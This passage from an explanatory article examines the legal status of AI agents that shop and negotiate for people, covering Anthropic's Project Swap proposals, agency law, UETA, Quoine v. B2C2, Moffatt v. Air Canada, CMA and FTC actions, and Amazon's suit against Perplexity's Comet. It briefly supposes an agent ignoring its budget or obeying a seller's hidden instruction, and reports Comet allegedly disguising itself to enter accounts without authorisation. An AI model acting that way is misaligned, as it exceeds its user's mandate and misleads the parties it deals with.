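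Anthropic's Project Swap researchers proposed certifying agents and also looked to other professions. According to Realtid, they note that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams.

A best-price duty is easier to enforce for shares, which have a public market price, than for a used bicycle. Certification is difficult because companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may behave differently. An exam would also miss the main problem in Project Swap, the agents' limited knowledge of their clients. The researchers also proposed testing whether an agent has understood its client. This could detect the problem, but someone would have to set a pass mark and each client would have to spend time on the test.

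### Who is bound by the agreement

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". No rules have been written specifically for such models, but existing law already covers part of the question. The traditional law of agency concerns people and organisations. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* explains that the French Civil Code limits a representative to the mandate given by the principal, and that an AI agent doesn't fit this law because it is not a person.

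American law treats the software as its user's tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, recognises contracts between two "electronic agents", even if no person reviewed the terms. A buyer may therefore owe whatever price their agent accepted. The act was written with automated ordering systems in mind, and it is less clear how a court would rule if a language model ignored its budget or followed a seller's hidden instruction.

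*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) shows how hard it can be to escape an automated deal. After a technical fault, trading programs acting for two sides exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The trading platform reversed the deals, but Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test would be hard to apply to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because nobody writes its prices or tactics into the code.

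A company can also be responsible for a chat assistant that only gives information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

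Consumer regulators have taken the same position. Guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in 2026 makes businesses responsible for what their AI agents do to customers, just as they are for what their employees do, even if another company supplied the agent. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission applied its ordinary advertising rules in 2024 to DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Both examples protect customers from a business's claims or agents, and are much less relevant to a consumer whose own agent gets a bad price. That consumer would have to show that the company behind the agent had broken a promise or a legal duty.

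A user's permission may not be enough for an agent to use an online shop. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent could shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser and entered accounts without Amazon's authorisation. Perplexity replied that the agent acted for the customer and should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

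Amazon has also cut Muse off from shopping on its site, according to Under30CEO's *AI Phone Calls Go Mainstream as Meta Muse Dials Businesses* (2026). A signed mandate would not resolve such disputes, because it proves only what the customer has allowed. If large shops can exclude outside agents, customers may have to use the shops' own assistants, which work for the sellers.
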